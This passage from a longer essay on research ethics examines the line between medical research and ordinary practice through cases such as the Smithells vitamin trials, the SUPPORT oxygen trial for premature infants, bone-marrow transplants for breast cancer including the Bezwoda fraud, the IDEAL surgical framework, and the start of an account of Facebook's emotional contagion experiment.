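Smithells's later work shows the harm that blocking a comparison can do. Smithells suspected that vitamins taken around conception could prevent neural tube defects such as spina bifida, and proposed a randomized trial among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. Hospital ethics committees turned it down because half the women would have received a placebo. Smithells and colleagues instead gave vitamins to women who agreed to take them, and used women who hadn't taken any as the comparison group. In 1980 they reported one recurrence among 178 pregnancies in the vitamin group and 13 among 260 in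 the comparison group.

That was a large difference, but the women who took vitamins might have been at lower risk anyway, and doctors argued about the result for a decade. In 1991 Britain's Medical Research Council published a randomized trial that settled the question. Among 1,195 pregnancies, six were affected in the groups that took folic acid and 21 in the similarly sized groups that did not. The committees had wanted to avoid withholding vitamins from women in the study, but women outside it were already going without, and continued to while doctors argued.

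In a 2001 essay on "double standards" in consent, Iain Chalmers, who helped found the Cochrane Collaboration to review medical evidence, and the stroke physician Richard Lindley turned Smithells's remark into a general argument. A doctor who feels certain about a treatment can prescribe it after a brief explanation, but one who admits uncertainty and wants to resolve it in a trial has to explain far more. Chalmers and Lindley thought this rewarded unjustified confidence. They wanted the same standard for both doctors, based on what the patient needs to know.

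People who run trials have put the point more bluntly. *A trial on unruptured intracranial aneurysms (the TEAM trial)* reports on a failed study of whether to treat bulging brain arteries that haven't burst. It blames the separation of research from care, which it says condemns physicians "to practice an unverifiable medicine". The trialists had reason to be angry after losing their study, and ethics rules don't cause all difficulties with recruitment. But they recognize, as Jonas's account does not, that research methods also serve the patient being treated now, because without them nobody knows whether the treatment is any good.

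### Five supposed marks of research

In January 2013 the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, published a supplement with two linked papers by the same six authors, including Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Peter Pronovost. Beauchamp and Pronovost were not neutral observers, since Beauchamp had written for the National Commission and OHRP had investigated Pronovost's Michigan project. The first paper examined five features that people use to tell research from practice. The first two belong to the official definition, and the other three are beliefs about what research does to patients.

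**Generalizable knowledge.** The group's main example was childhood cancer. Doctors treat an extremely high proportion of these children in multi-hospital studies, and specialists regard joining one as the standard of care. The same plan treats the child and produces general knowledge. Generality also comes in degrees. A surgeon's complication rate may apply only to that surgeon's future patients, while a drug trial's results may apply to everyone with the disease.

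The group anticipated the objection that one can always separate taking a measurement for the patient's sake from analyzing it later for science. They answered that practice would now be worse without continuous learning. That gives hospitals a strong reason to combine the two activities, but it doesn't show that the two can't be distinguished. In 2008 OHRP had distinguished them in Pronovost's own project by ruling separately on the hospitals' program and Hopkins's analysis.

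**Systematic investigation.** US hospitals must collect data systematically to be accredited, and insurers routinely analyze claims. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses its patient records to improve services and to produce wider knowledge. Systematic data collection therefore can't be what makes something research. The group noted that emphasizing the word "investigation" might save the definition, but that may just mean research, which would make the definition circular.

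Several systematic reviews had found that patients in trials do no worse than patients treated outside them, though the group described the evidence as limited. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, estimated that more than half of the treatments in use lacked adequate evidence that they work. For example, about 40,000 women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant because of weak early results, while only about 1,000 joined the trial that tested it. The trial found considerable harm and no advantage over standard treatment.

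Studies often add visits and tests that the patient doesn't need. Ordinary care does too, through duplicated tests, poorly coordinated appointments and procedures with no proven benefit. Medical records leak in both settings. The group found no evidence showing which setting imposes more unnecessary burden overall.

Critics of trials say that a fixed protocol takes decisions away from the patient's own doctor. But in ordinary care, insurers also restrict what doctors can order, and which operation a patient gets may depend on where the patient lives or which surgeon is available. Some trials also leave patients a good deal of freedom. In one large study of schizophrenia drugs, patients could switch to another drug without leaving the trial.

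The group concluded that the line between research and practice overprotects people in harmless studies and underprotects patients who receive unproven treatment or whose surgeon rarely performs the operation. These patients are in many respects experimental subjects, but nobody learns from their outcomes.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that research as a class is more dangerous than care. It can't establish that any particular trial is safe, because an average over all trials includes many that add almost no risk. The group also left aside the argument that Jonas and Levine cared about most. They explained in a note that they omitted the investigator's intention from their list because they believed it matters morally mainly when it leads to worse care or heavier burdens for the patient, which a defender of the distinction would deny.

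### Seven obligations instead of one line

The second paper, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass, Goodman and colleagues, 2013), proposes a replacement. It starts from the idea of a health system that continuously studies its own routine care and applies the results to that care. Its basic category is the "learning activity", which must deliver health care or use individuals' health information, and must also aim to improve clinical practice or the systems that provide care. A drug trial, a hospital's safety audit and an insurer's study of its costs can all count. The framework sets out seven obligations, most of which fall on researchers, clinicians, health system administrators, payers (such as insurers) and purchasers (such as employers).

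| Obligation | Who bears it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Respect patients' rights and dignity | All five groups | Ask whether the activity limits patients' choices, and how much those choices matter to them |
| Respect clinicians' judgment | All except clinicians | Ask whether restricting that judgment would affect patients' health or autonomy |
| Give each patient optimal care | All five, but researchers only if they also treat the patients | Compare the expected clinical benefit with what patients would otherwise have had |
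| Avoid nonclinical risks and burdens | All five groups | Compare effects on such things as privacy, money and time with those of usual care |
| Address unjust health inequalities | All five groups | Ask who would bear the burdens and who would benefit, and whether the activity could narrow the gap |
| Learn continuously | All five groups | Contribute to sound learning as part of the job |
| Contribute to improving care | Patients | Join activities that are acceptable without express consent, and consider joining others |

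Faden and colleagues read the first obligation more narrowly than many bioethicists do. They think respecting autonomy is mainly about letting people shape the course of their lives according to their own values. Repeating a simple laboratory test more or less often seldom affects a patient's ability to do that, so hospital staff can study how often to repeat it without asking each patient. Clinicians' judgment also carries less weight when little evidence supports it. They wrote that, for most patients with high blood pressure, hardly any evidence supported a doctor's preference for one first-choice drug over another.

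The seventh obligation is the most radical, because research ethics had traditionally assumed that patients have no duty to take part in studies. Faden and colleagues give two reasons for this obligation. First, everyone has an interest in a good, affordable health system, which nobody can build without information from nearly all patients. Second, patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so they owe something comparable in return. Paying for their care doesn't meet this obligation, because money can't replace the information.

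The duty would normally require patients to let their hospital include them in a registry, review their records with names removed, or interview them about their care, provided the data were secure and the work was likely to improve care. They would have no duty to join a randomized trial of a new device, which would still need their express consent. Between these cases, the health system would ask for consent whenever an activity might worsen someone's care or add to its burdens. Under the rule in the slides *Ethics for a learning health*, the more an activity compromises any of the first four obligations, the more oversight and patient authorization it needs.

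For everything else, patients would get general notice through waiting-room posters, newsletters and websites that list current projects. This is less than consent, since a patient who reads the poster and objects has no obvious way to opt out. Faden and colleagues say patients in such a system must take part in the integrated learning as a condition of being treated there. That may be fair where people have a choice of hospital, but it is harder to defend where only one is within reach. The argument from reciprocity also works only if the people who supply the information can afford the better care that results.

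The seven obligations have no order of priority, and the authors left conflicts among them to be settled case by case. They also postponed setting criteria for which activities need review and which need consent. A hospital that adopted the framework in 2013 would have had a list of relevant questions but no rule for deciding close cases.

### What defenders of the distinction reply

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who also wanted to integrate research and care. In 2011 Emily Largent, Steven Joffe and Franklin Miller argued that doing so could give patients better care now and in the future, though Miller had defended a sharp boundary five years earlier. Responding to the 2013 papers, the three welcomed the proposal but thought that the distinction between research and care has more moral force than Faden and colleagues allowed, that the framework leaves the role of independent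 oversight unclear, and that it neglects stewardship as a guiding obligation.

The objection about oversight is serious. Under the framework, somebody has to judge whether a project compromises patients' care or choices. If the hospital judges its own project, it has an interest in answering no. The Belmont rule at least takes the decision away from the people who want to do the study. Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* warns that if officials redefined research relative to practice, some activities would lose the ethical standards that now apply to them. It adds that people easily lose sight of this when they value efficiency above the persons in the study, especially if the investigator or the hospital has a stake in the result.

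Jansen defends the distinction itself. Supporters of learning health systems say that some research has no dominant purpose because the health system designs it both to treat patients and to produce knowledge. Jansen doubts this, and the idea of an orienting purpose offers a way to check. Suppose a clinician in a randomized comparison comes to think that a patient would do better on the other drug. The project puts care first if the patient can switch at once, but it puts the study first if the patient must stay on the assigned drug until the next scheduled visit to keep the data clean. In the second case, the patient ought to know that beforehand. This test depends on how a project handles conflicts, so it can work even when the project's documents describe both purposes as equal.

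Jansen concludes that much of this research needs more elaborate consent than its supporters admit, but that some doesn't. To separate the two, Jansen revives clinical equipoise, an idea that research ethicists had largely abandoned. In Jansen's formulation, it requires that nobody knows one treatment in a trial to be better than another, and that there is no good evidence for a better treatment outside the trial. Its original purpose was to reconcile trials with a doctor's duty to the patient, because a patient in such a trial doesn't receive treatment that anyone knows to be inferior.

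Critics objected that requiring equipoise would rule out valuable trials, such as tests of an unproven depression drug when proven ones exist. Miller and the physician Howard Brody added that the requirement holds research to the standards of treatment, which confuses two different activities. Jansen uses equipoise more modestly, to help decide how demanding consent should be. When the options are equal as far as anyone knows, randomization doesn't sacrifice the patient's interests to science, so there is less danger of exploitation and consent may be less demanding. Otherwise, the patient is giving something up and has to understand and accept that. Jansen adds that equipoise doesn't justify withholding information from patients.

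The two camps nearly agree about the blood pressure study. Jansen's argument allows simpler consent because the drugs are equally good as far as anyone knows, and Faden and colleagues would allow it because patients lose little from the choice. They still disagree about whether patients owe it to others to take part, and about whether a research purpose must be justified to patients when it doesn't affect their care. More outcome data can't settle either question, but it could help with the narrower claim that patients in trials do as well as patients outside them. That claim is better supported for comparisons of familiar treatments than for tests of new ones.

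### Oxygen for premature infants

The SUPPORT trial (Surfactant, Positive Pressure, and Oxygenation Randomized Trial) is a much harder case for these arguments than a comparison of blood pressure pills. Very premature infants often need extra oxygen, but too much can damage the growing blood vessels of the retina (retinopathy of prematurity) and cause blindness, while too little can damage the brain or kill. In the early 2000s, doctors commonly tried to keep infants' blood oxygen saturation between 85% and 95%, but nobody knew which part of that range was best.

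Between 2005 and 2009, a research network funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) enrolled 1,316 infants born after 24 to 27 completed weeks of pregnancy. Investigators randomly assigned 654 of them to a target oxygen saturation of 85% to 89% and 662 to a target of 91% to 95%. A second randomization compared two kinds of breathing support. The investigators altered the oxygen monitors so that staff wouldn't know which group an infant was in. Staff in both groups aimed for a displayed reading of 88% to 92%, while the true figure was up to three points lower or higher, depending on the group. Outside the study range, the monitors gradually returned to true values.

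The investigators published the results in 2010. Severe retinopathy affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower-oxygen group and 17.9% in the higher-oxygen group. But 19.9% of the lower-oxygen infants died before leaving the hospital, compared with 16.2% of the others. The difference in deaths only just reached statistical significance. A 2018 analysis that pooled SUPPORT with four similar trials, covering nearly 5,000 infants, found death rates of 19.9% in the lower-oxygen groups and 17.1% in the higher-oxygen groups, so the lower target probably does increase deaths. Before these trials, hospitals that aimed for lower oxygen levels had been exposing infants to that risk without knowing it.

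In March 2013 OHRP wrote to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, that its consent form had failed to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks. The form stated that because all the treatments were standard care, there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". The only risk it listed from the oxygen monitoring was skin irritation from the sensor. OHRP thought parents should have been told that the study might change their baby's chances of blindness, brain damage and death. It found similar problems in forms from other hospitals.

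The finding divided bioethicists. Two groups, each with more than forty signatories, published opposing letters in the New England Journal of Medicine. NIH's leaders defended the trial, while the consumer group Public Citizen thought OHRP had been too lenient. In June 2013 OHRP suspended its action against the university until it could issue guidance, but it did not withdraw the finding.

Much of the argument was about whether joining the trial had added any risk. The investigators' defenders pointed out that both targets lay within the accepted range, and that enrolled infants had died less often than eligible infants who were not enrolled. The difference in deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mothers of enrolled infants had on average received better care before the birth. OHRP replied that the trial had changed the infants' treatment. Many would otherwise have been kept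 near the middle of the range, or wherever their doctors thought best, and the study randomly assigned each of them to the upper or lower end.

Whether the trial added risk depends on how a given baby would otherwise have been treated. By the trial's own figures, an enrolled baby with an even chance of either oxygen target had about an 18% risk of dying before discharge, nearly two percentage points more than in the higher-oxygen group and nearly two points less than in the lower one. Assuming hospitals outside the trial would have had the same results, enrollment raised the risk of death for a baby whose hospital would have used the higher target and reduced it for one whose hospital would have used the lower. The effects on eye disease ran the other way. Nobody could have done this calculation in 2005, but it explains how both sides could point to real infants who supported their case.

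The investigators were comparing the two oxygen targets because they thought the choice might affect infants' eyes and survival, and death was part of the main outcome they measured. Doctors had known since the 1950s that restricting oxygen to save infants' sight could lead to more deaths. The investigators could say that they counted deaths because an infant who dies can't develop retinopathy, and that they hadn't expected a difference in survival. A parent asked to consent to a randomly chosen target would still want to know about the danger, even if the average risk was the same inside and outside the trial.

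The therapeutic misconception was a danger here too. A form that describes everything as standard care can lead parents to think that doctors will adjust the oxygen to suit their baby, when the study had fixed the target and altered the monitors. The defenders of stricter consent were right about this. The framework of Faden and colleagues would probably have led to the same conclusion, because a choice that may trade sight against survival matters to parents far more than the timing of a blood test. Jansen's version of equipoise might have permitted the trial and even simpler consent, but it would not have allowed researchers to leave out what the trial was testing.

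The case supports the critics in a different way, because a parent whose baby wasn't in the trial was no better informed. That baby's unit also chose an oxygen target, perhaps 85% to 89%, without knowing its effect on survival, and no rule required anyone to explain this or count the deaths. If it was wrong to omit the uncertainty from a consent form, it is hard to see why it was acceptable to omit it from a bedside conversation.

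OHRP's 2014 draft guidance, which dealt only with research, counted a risk as a risk of the research if assessing it was one of the study's goals, even when patients face the same risk in ordinary care. This would have ruled out the defense that the SUPPORT consent form relied on. It would also have put most randomized comparisons of standard treatments above minimal risk, so no IRB could have waived consent for them. The blood pressure study would then have needed much the same formal consent as a trial in which infants might die.

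Some of the families sued, but in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because they couldn't show that taking part had injured their children. The ruling depended on whether the trial had caused harm, so it didn't answer the ethical question of what parents should have been told.

### Relaxing the rules for research or raising them for practice

A double standard between research and treatment can be removed by loosening the rules for research or by tightening the rules for treatment. Smithells's complaint would be resolved if doctors needed no permission to give a new drug to half their patients, or if they needed permission to give it to all of them. Critics often make the same argument about inconsistency but draw different conclusions.

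The case for relaxing consent rules is strongest when a study compares treatments already in wide use, adds little to the risk of ordinary care, and involves a choice that patients have no particular reason to care about. The FDA moved partway in this direction in December 2023, when it issued a rule that lets IRBs waive or simplify consent for minimal-risk clinical investigations, as the Common Rule already did. Simpler rules would make more comparisons possible, which might later reduce harm in ordinary care. They would not have directly helped the 40,000 women who received high-dose chemotherapy, because that treatment received too little scrutiny.

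Raising the standard for risky practice would address that problem, but it is much harder. If more than half of treatments lack adequate evidence, no committee could review every use of them in advance. Faden and colleagues explicitly reject extending the research review system to ordinary care. They would instead require hospitals and clinicians to study the effects of the innovations they introduce and of older practices that nobody has tested rigorously. That would produce knowledge for later patients, but it wouldn't stop a surgeon from trying a dangerous operation on the first patient.

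Disclosure would be an easier way to raise the standard. A neonatal unit could tell parents which oxygen target it uses, that other hospitals use a different one, and that nobody knows which is safer. This needs no committee and would give families outside a trial some of what OHRP wanted for families in one. But parents with a critically ill newborn may gain little from hearing about every uncertainty in the baby's care. The same objection applies to long consent forms for trials, as Chalmers and Lindley's demand for a common standard implies.

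One can also reject the distinction without wanting less review. *What makes public health studies ethical?* presents a Canadian framework that treats public health research and practice together. It concedes that research oversight is often too bureaucratic, but rejects calls to exempt such work from ethics review.

The National Commission worried about unproven treatments but had authority only over research, and reformers now face a similar imbalance. HHS and the FDA can loosen consent rules for research because they already control those rules. They have no comparable power over what a doctor tells a patient about an untested use of an approved drug. Officials who accept the critics' whole argument can therefore relax consent for research much more easily than they can strengthen it for treatment.

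## When should an untested new procedure be formally studied?

A surgeon who tries a new operation to help one patient is usually not doing research, because the surgeon isn't trying to learn anything general. But the operation may also lack the "reasonable expectation of success" that the Belmont Report associates with practice. Using a new or untested procedure to help a patient, and not as part of a study, is called innovative practice. *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation* (2025) lists anesthesia and coronary bypass surgery among the successes of innovative practice, and thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy and metal-on-metal hip replacements among the failures.

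### Advice that nobody has to follow

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects did not consider a procedure research just because it was new, but it wanted radically new procedures to become "the object of formal research at an early stage". The Belmont Report's later discussion of beneficence gives a reason for this. Doctors have to learn what is harmful to avoid harming people, and research sometimes shows that an accepted routine practice is dangerous.

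The Belmont Report doesn't say how new a procedure must be to count as radically new, or how early the research should begin. It makes "medical practice committees, for example" responsible for insisting on research, but gives them no power to stop a doctor who refuses. Beauchamp and Saghai found that an earlier draft was more specific, listing hospital boards, tissue committees, professional societies and the physician organizations that reviewed standards of care. The final report, unlike most of the Commission's reports, made no specific recommendations for administrative action, as the government notice that published it pointed out. A hospital that lets a radical new operation spread without a study doesn't violate the Common Rule.

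Guidance elsewhere is not much firmer. *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation* (2022) compared British policies with publications from the United States, Canada and Australia. Several of these documents recommended that a hospital committee review significantly changed procedures, but none made clear when a surgeon has to set up a study with ethics approval. Britain's Health Research Authority comes closer to the rule Levine proposed in 1975. It treats a change from accepted standards of care as a sign of research, but doesn't say how big the change must be.

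A company generally can't sell a new drug in the United States until trials have satisfied the FDA, whereas *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* (2019) describes the development of new surgical procedures as largely unregulated. Doctors can also use approved drugs in new ways without such trials, which is how one of the most toxic cancer treatments of the 1990s reached tens of thousands of women before anyone knew whether it worked.

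### Bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s many oncologists came to believe that if some chemotherapy drugs shrank tumors more at higher doses, very high doses might help women with breast cancer live longer. Such doses destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors collected blood-forming stem cells from each woman's marrow or bloodstream, gave her the drugs, and returned the cells through a vein. If her marrow didn't recover, she would probably die within weeks or months.

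Lerner and Robertson (2006) write in *When There Are No Randomized Controlled Trials* that no federal regulation required anyone to test the procedure, because the drugs were already approved as cancer treatments. Rettig, Jacobson and colleagues (2004) likewise contrast the procedure with new drugs, which the FDA requires to go through a phase 3 trial, a large randomized comparison with existing treatment.

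Researchers did study the procedure, but mostly in ways that couldn't answer the question. Between 1984 and 1993, they presented 86 studies, none of them randomized, at the annual meetings of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). A 1993 study by the oncologist William Peters and colleagues found that transplant patients went longer without a relapse than earlier patients who had received other treatment. Such comparisons make a harsh treatment look better than it is, because doctors offer it to women who seem strong enough to survive it, and those women would probably have done better than average anyway.

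Insurers were the main obstacle. Many refused to pay, and reviews sponsored by the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association repeatedly found too little evidence to support the procedure. Patients sued, and news stories featured desperately ill young mothers whose insurers had turned them down. Eleven states eventually ordered insurers to cover the procedure, and the federal government required the same of its employees' health plans. Providers also had financial reasons to offer it. A single transplant commonly cost $150,000 to $200,000 in the early to mid-1990s, and some well-known oncologists had a financial stake in for-profit centers that performed it. Lerner and Robertson were not neutral, since they worked for ECRI, a nonprofit whose critical 1995 assessment had angered the procedure's supporters. But Rettig and colleagues, who interviewed participants on all sides, also found that litigation,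 advocacy and state mandates drove the procedure's use.

Nobody seems to have directly counted the women who had the treatment outside trials. Mello and Brennan (2001), in *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant*, put the total for the 1990s at more than 41,000 patients. Fewer than 10% of the women treated in that decade were in a randomized trial, according to Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010) in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* Together these figures imply that about 37,000 or more were not. Other estimates of the total are lower, at about 30,000 in Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* and more than 20,000 in an essay by the patient advocate Musa Mayer. Even the lowest total implies that about 18,000 women had the treatment without contributing to a comparison that could show whether it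 worked. Some of them were in uncontrolled studies, so not all of this treatment was practice in the Belmont sense.

The randomized trials struggled to enroll women because the transplant was easy to get elsewhere. Researchers expected to enroll about 1,000 women in two studies in about three years, but it took seven, according to a 1999 *New York Times* article excerpted on the website Testing Treatments. A woman who joined might be assigned to standard chemotherapy, which she could avoid by going to another hospital. She also had to sign a form saying that her prognosis was poor and that there was no evidence the transplant was any better. Outside the trial, an enthusiastic doctor could tell her that a transplant might save her life. This is the double standard that Chalmers and Lindley complained about, and here it slowed the trials and was unfair to the doctors who ran them.

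In May 1999, investigators presented two American trials and a Swedish one at ASCO's annual meeting. None found that the transplant improved overall survival, and a Dutch trial had found no benefit the year before. Cochrane's *High-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* later combined 14 trials with 5,600 participants, all women whose cancer had spread only to nearby lymph nodes but who had a high risk of recurrence. Five-year survival was the same with or without the transplant, to within about four percent, but deaths caused by treatment were about eight times as common in the high-dose groups.

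Cochrane's *High dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* found six trials in women whose cancer had spread further. Treatment killed 15 of 437 women in the high-dose groups and 2 of 413 in the others. Women in the high-dose groups went longer before their cancer progressed, so the tumor responses doctors had seen were real. But the reviewers found no significant gain in survival, which was what most patients hoped for.

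### The trials that weren't trials

Two randomized trials by Werner Bezwoda of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg had reported a benefit. The first, in 1995, reported that women with metastatic cancer lived longer after high-dose treatment, and it helped persuade doctors and patients that it worked. The second, on women at high risk of recurrence, appeared alongside the negative results in May 1999 and seemed to contradict them.

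Auditors then went to Johannesburg and searched more than 15,000 sets of medical records for the 90 patients in the 1995 trial, but found only 61 of the patients (Weiss, Gill and Hudis, 2001, *An On-Site Audit of the South African Trial of High-Dose Chemotherapy*). Just 27 of these had records complete enough to check their eligibility, and 18 of the 27 were ineligible. Only 25 appeared to have received their assigned treatment, and 22 of those were in the high-dose group, which left almost no comparison group. Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge (2001), in *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa*, also covered the second trial. They reported no evidence of acceptable randomization in either trial and judged the results of both unusable.

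Bezwoda had also stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the 1995 trial and nine others, but it had reviewed none of them. Oncology NEWS International's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent*, whose headline misdates the trial by ten years, reports that the auditors found no consent forms and concluded that somebody had written the protocol only when the later study came under audit. The chair of the university's review board said that the board had a strict policy before a study began but had never checked published papers against its records. Calling the work research therefore protected neither the patients, who had no committee looking after them, nor doctors elsewhere, who relied on a comparison that had never taken place.

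### What the delay cost

Use fell quickly once the real results were public. Howard and colleagues analyzed registry data on 15,847 transplants in the United States and found that within a year of the 1999 meeting, monthly transplants had fallen to less than a fifth of their peak. Other treatments that failed in trials have usually declined much more slowly. If the American trials had recruited on schedule, use might have fallen about four years earlier. The delay mattered because the procedure was most popular in the late 1990s.

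The harm done in those years is hard to state as a number of lives lost, because overall survival in the trials was about equal. The treatment killed some women and may have helped others live somewhat longer. But patients and their families accepted severe side effects, long hospital stays and an added chance of early death for no overall gain. Mayer (2005), in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, describes a friend from a breast cancer support group who won a second transplant in court and died six months later from bone marrow damage, not from the cancer.

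Howard and colleagues expected hospitals with better survival figures to keep offering the procedure longer, but they found that hospitals with good and bad results gave it up at about the same rate. Most hospitals stopped more because they ran out of patients than because they decided to. Hospitals seem to have learned little from their own experience about whether to keep offering the treatment.

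### Rules that surgeons wrote for themselves

Surgeons had been thinking about this problem since the early days of organ transplantation. Francis Moore, chief of surgery at the Boston hospital where the first successful human kidney transplant took place in 1954, proposed conditions that a team should meet before trying a new operation on patients. The operation needed a solid basis in laboratory work, the team needed enough skill and experience, which Moore called "field strength", and the hospital needed to be stable and have a sound ethical climate. Moore also wanted surgeons to do this work openly, so that colleagues and the public could judge it.

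Conditions like these keep reckless or incompetent teams from starting. They would have done less to prevent the breast cancer transplants, whose advocates worked at places like Duke University and Sloan Kettering and published in leading journals. A qualified team can still be wrong about whether its treatment works, and Moore's conditions don't set a point by which it has to find out.

The IDEAL framework addresses the timing. Its name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. According to *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* (2024), a group of surgeons and research methodologists first published it in 2009 and updated it in 2019. It asks for different evidence as a procedure matures:

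| Stage | Who receives the procedure | What the surgeons should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | Nobody | Work on simulators or animals |
| 1: Idea | A handful of carefully chosen patients | Describe the first uses and show that the procedure is possible |
| 2a: Development | A few selected patients, usually at one center | Record each change to the technique until it is stable |
| 2b: Exploration | More patients, at several centers | Agree on what the procedure is and who should get it, follow patients forward in time, and test whether a randomized trial is feasible |
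| 3: Assessment | Enough patients for a comparison | Compare the procedure with standard treatment, preferably in a randomized trial |
| 4: Long-term study | Patients in routine care | Use registries to watch for late or rare problems |

IDEAL answers a fair complaint about testing operations like drugs. A drug's formula is fixed before the first trial, but surgeons keep adjusting an operation and get better at it with practice, so a large trial in the first year might test a clumsy early version. Under IDEAL, study begins with the first few cases, which surgeons should report in an open registry, and the randomized trial comes once the technique is stable. A 2026 adaptation to medical AI, *From scanner to scalpel*, keeps the stages but doesn't judge maturity by the number of patients, since developers can train an algorithm on millions of records before any doctor uses it.

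By IDEAL's standards, the breast cancer transplants were ready for a randomized trial by the early 1990s at the latest. More than 2,500 had taken place at many centers by 1993, and early results looked promising. But IDEAL is also voluntary. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (2024) notes that surgeons have not widely adopted it and sometimes misapply it. One difficulty is that they must decide for themselves which stage they have reached. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (2025) found that most studies citing IDEAL followed it closely, although one included 37 patients in what it called the first stage. Surgeons who have never heard of the framework or choose to ignore it are a bigger problem, and that review could not include them.

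In the transplant case, only the insurers had real power outside the hospitals to slow the procedure. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a book on the episode, told Oncology NEWS International that a partnership of government researchers, insurers, clinicians and patients should manage the move from promising early studies to publicly funded randomized trials. Insurers could then pay for a treatment only within a trial. This would have more force than Belmont's advice, but the public would have to trust whoever refused payment. When insurers tried to refuse in the 1990s, they lost to courts and legislatures that thought they were only protecting their profits.

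### Does early study keep help from patients?

Many clinicians object that formal study slows innovation. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* (2007) defends treating patients in ways that research hasn't yet proved, and warns that guidelines of any kind may hinder useful innovation. It also recognizes that ignorance carries risks. A psychiatrist whose patient has failed every standard drug can't wait years for a trial of an unusual combination, and there may never be a trial.

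The objection carries more emotional weight when the patient is dying. Mayer describes the Abigail Alliance, a group founded by relatives of cancer patients who couldn't get experimental drugs. It petitioned and then sued the FDA, arguing that dying people have a right to such drugs after a phase 1 trial, a small early test mainly of safety. It claimed that selling the drugs this early wouldn't interfere with later trials.

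The transplant trials are strong evidence against that claim, and Mayer gives another example. In 2002 an FDA advisory committee recommended early approval of the lung cancer drug gefitinib because tumors shrank in about 10% of patients. The manufacturer agreed to run its confirmatory trial overseas, because other companies had found it hard to recruit for such trials once a drug was on the market. The trial found no benefit for patients overall, and the FDA in effect withdrew the drug except for patients it was already helping. Other researchers had by then identified a genetic mutation in most of the patients who responded. So the people who testified that gefitinib had kept them alive may well have been right, even though the average patient didn't benefit. Doctors could not have learned which patients the drug would help by prescribing it without study, or from a trial that measured only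 the average effect.

Mayer had also once thought the benefit of such treatments obvious, but came to see broad access to the transplants as a mistake because it delayed finding out whether they worked. Nobody knew before the trials that the transplants helped, yet the dispute is usually described as a choice between helping today's patients and learning for tomorrow's, which assumes that they did. A woman assigned to standard chemotherapy didn't get the treatment she wanted, but she was just as likely to survive and much less likely to die from her care. Receiving a transplant outside a study made other women no safer and produced no knowledge for later patients.

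A controlled trial isn't always necessary or possible. When a treatment has a large and immediate effect, as anesthesia did, doctors can see that it works without a control group. When a patient's condition is so unusual that no trial is possible, a careful published account of what happened may be the only useful study. Demanding more would just stop the doctor from trying the procedure.

### Judging a new procedure in any field

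Belmont's phrase "radically new" has to be made more specific before anyone can apply it. One consideration is how far a procedure departs from what people already know. A surgeon who changes one stitch in a common operation can rely on thousands of earlier cases. But a procedure can be a large departure even when its ingredients are familiar. The transplants used approved drugs at doses many times higher than usual, so experience with ordinary doses was a poor guide to what would happen.

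The severity of the possible harm also matters, and so does whether anyone can undo it. If a drug gives a patient headaches, the doctor can stop it and try another. Nobody can reverse a lethal dose of chemotherapy, and a hip implant that fails after several years may be in thousands of people by then. A grave risk isn't always a reason to forbid a procedure, since a patient with a fatal disease may sensibly accept one, but when the risk is grave, a mistake about the benefit does more harm.

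The number that matters is how many people will receive the procedure if it catches on, not how many have had it so far. Breast cancer is common, so anyone in the mid-1980s could have foreseen that a popular new treatment would reach tens of thousands of women. A randomized trial would also have been easiest to fill then, because few hospitals offered the treatment and few patients had heard that it was their best hope.

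People most often overlook whether ordinary use would ever reveal a new procedure's harm. Thalidomide caused limb defects so rare and striking that doctors eventually noticed them without a trial, although only after many births. Harm from breast cancer transplants was harder to notice. Two years before they stopped performing them, the hospitals in Howard and colleagues' data averaged 1.6 of these transplants a month, or about 19 a year. At the death rate in the metastatic trials, a hospital of that size would have seen about two treatment deaths every three years, among women who were already very ill. The oxygen targets for premature infants in the SUPPORT trial were even harder to judge from the bedside, because death rates differed by only a few percentage points among babies who often died anyway. When a harm looks like the ordinary course of the disease, more experience without a comparison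 group won't reveal it, so a formal study should start before the procedure spreads.

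## Is comparing two versions worse than imposing one on everybody?

Comparing a new procedure with an old one is slow and expensive for hospitals. An internet company can compare two versions of a page quickly and cheaply by showing each to a random group of users and recording what each group does. Companies run these comparisons, called A/B tests, all the time, usually without telling anyone. They can also change a page for every user without asking. Smithells's complaint about drugs applies here too, because a company may attract more criticism for trying a change on half its users than for giving it to all of them.

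### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook's News Feed uses an algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts people see, because there are too many to show them all. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook had the algorithm leave out some posts because of their emotional content, in an experiment on 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, wanted to know whether people catch emotions from what friends write online. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People could still find the missing posts on their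 friends' own pages. Software counted the emotional words, so the researchers didn't read anyone's posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest change was a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of positive words, or one fewer in every thousand words written. Participants who posted anything wrote about 200 words each that week, so at this rate a person would have used one fewer positive word about every five weeks.

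The average user therefore came to little or no harm. But an average over so many people can hide a bigger effect on a few, such as users who were already depressed, and counting words measures feelings only indirectly.

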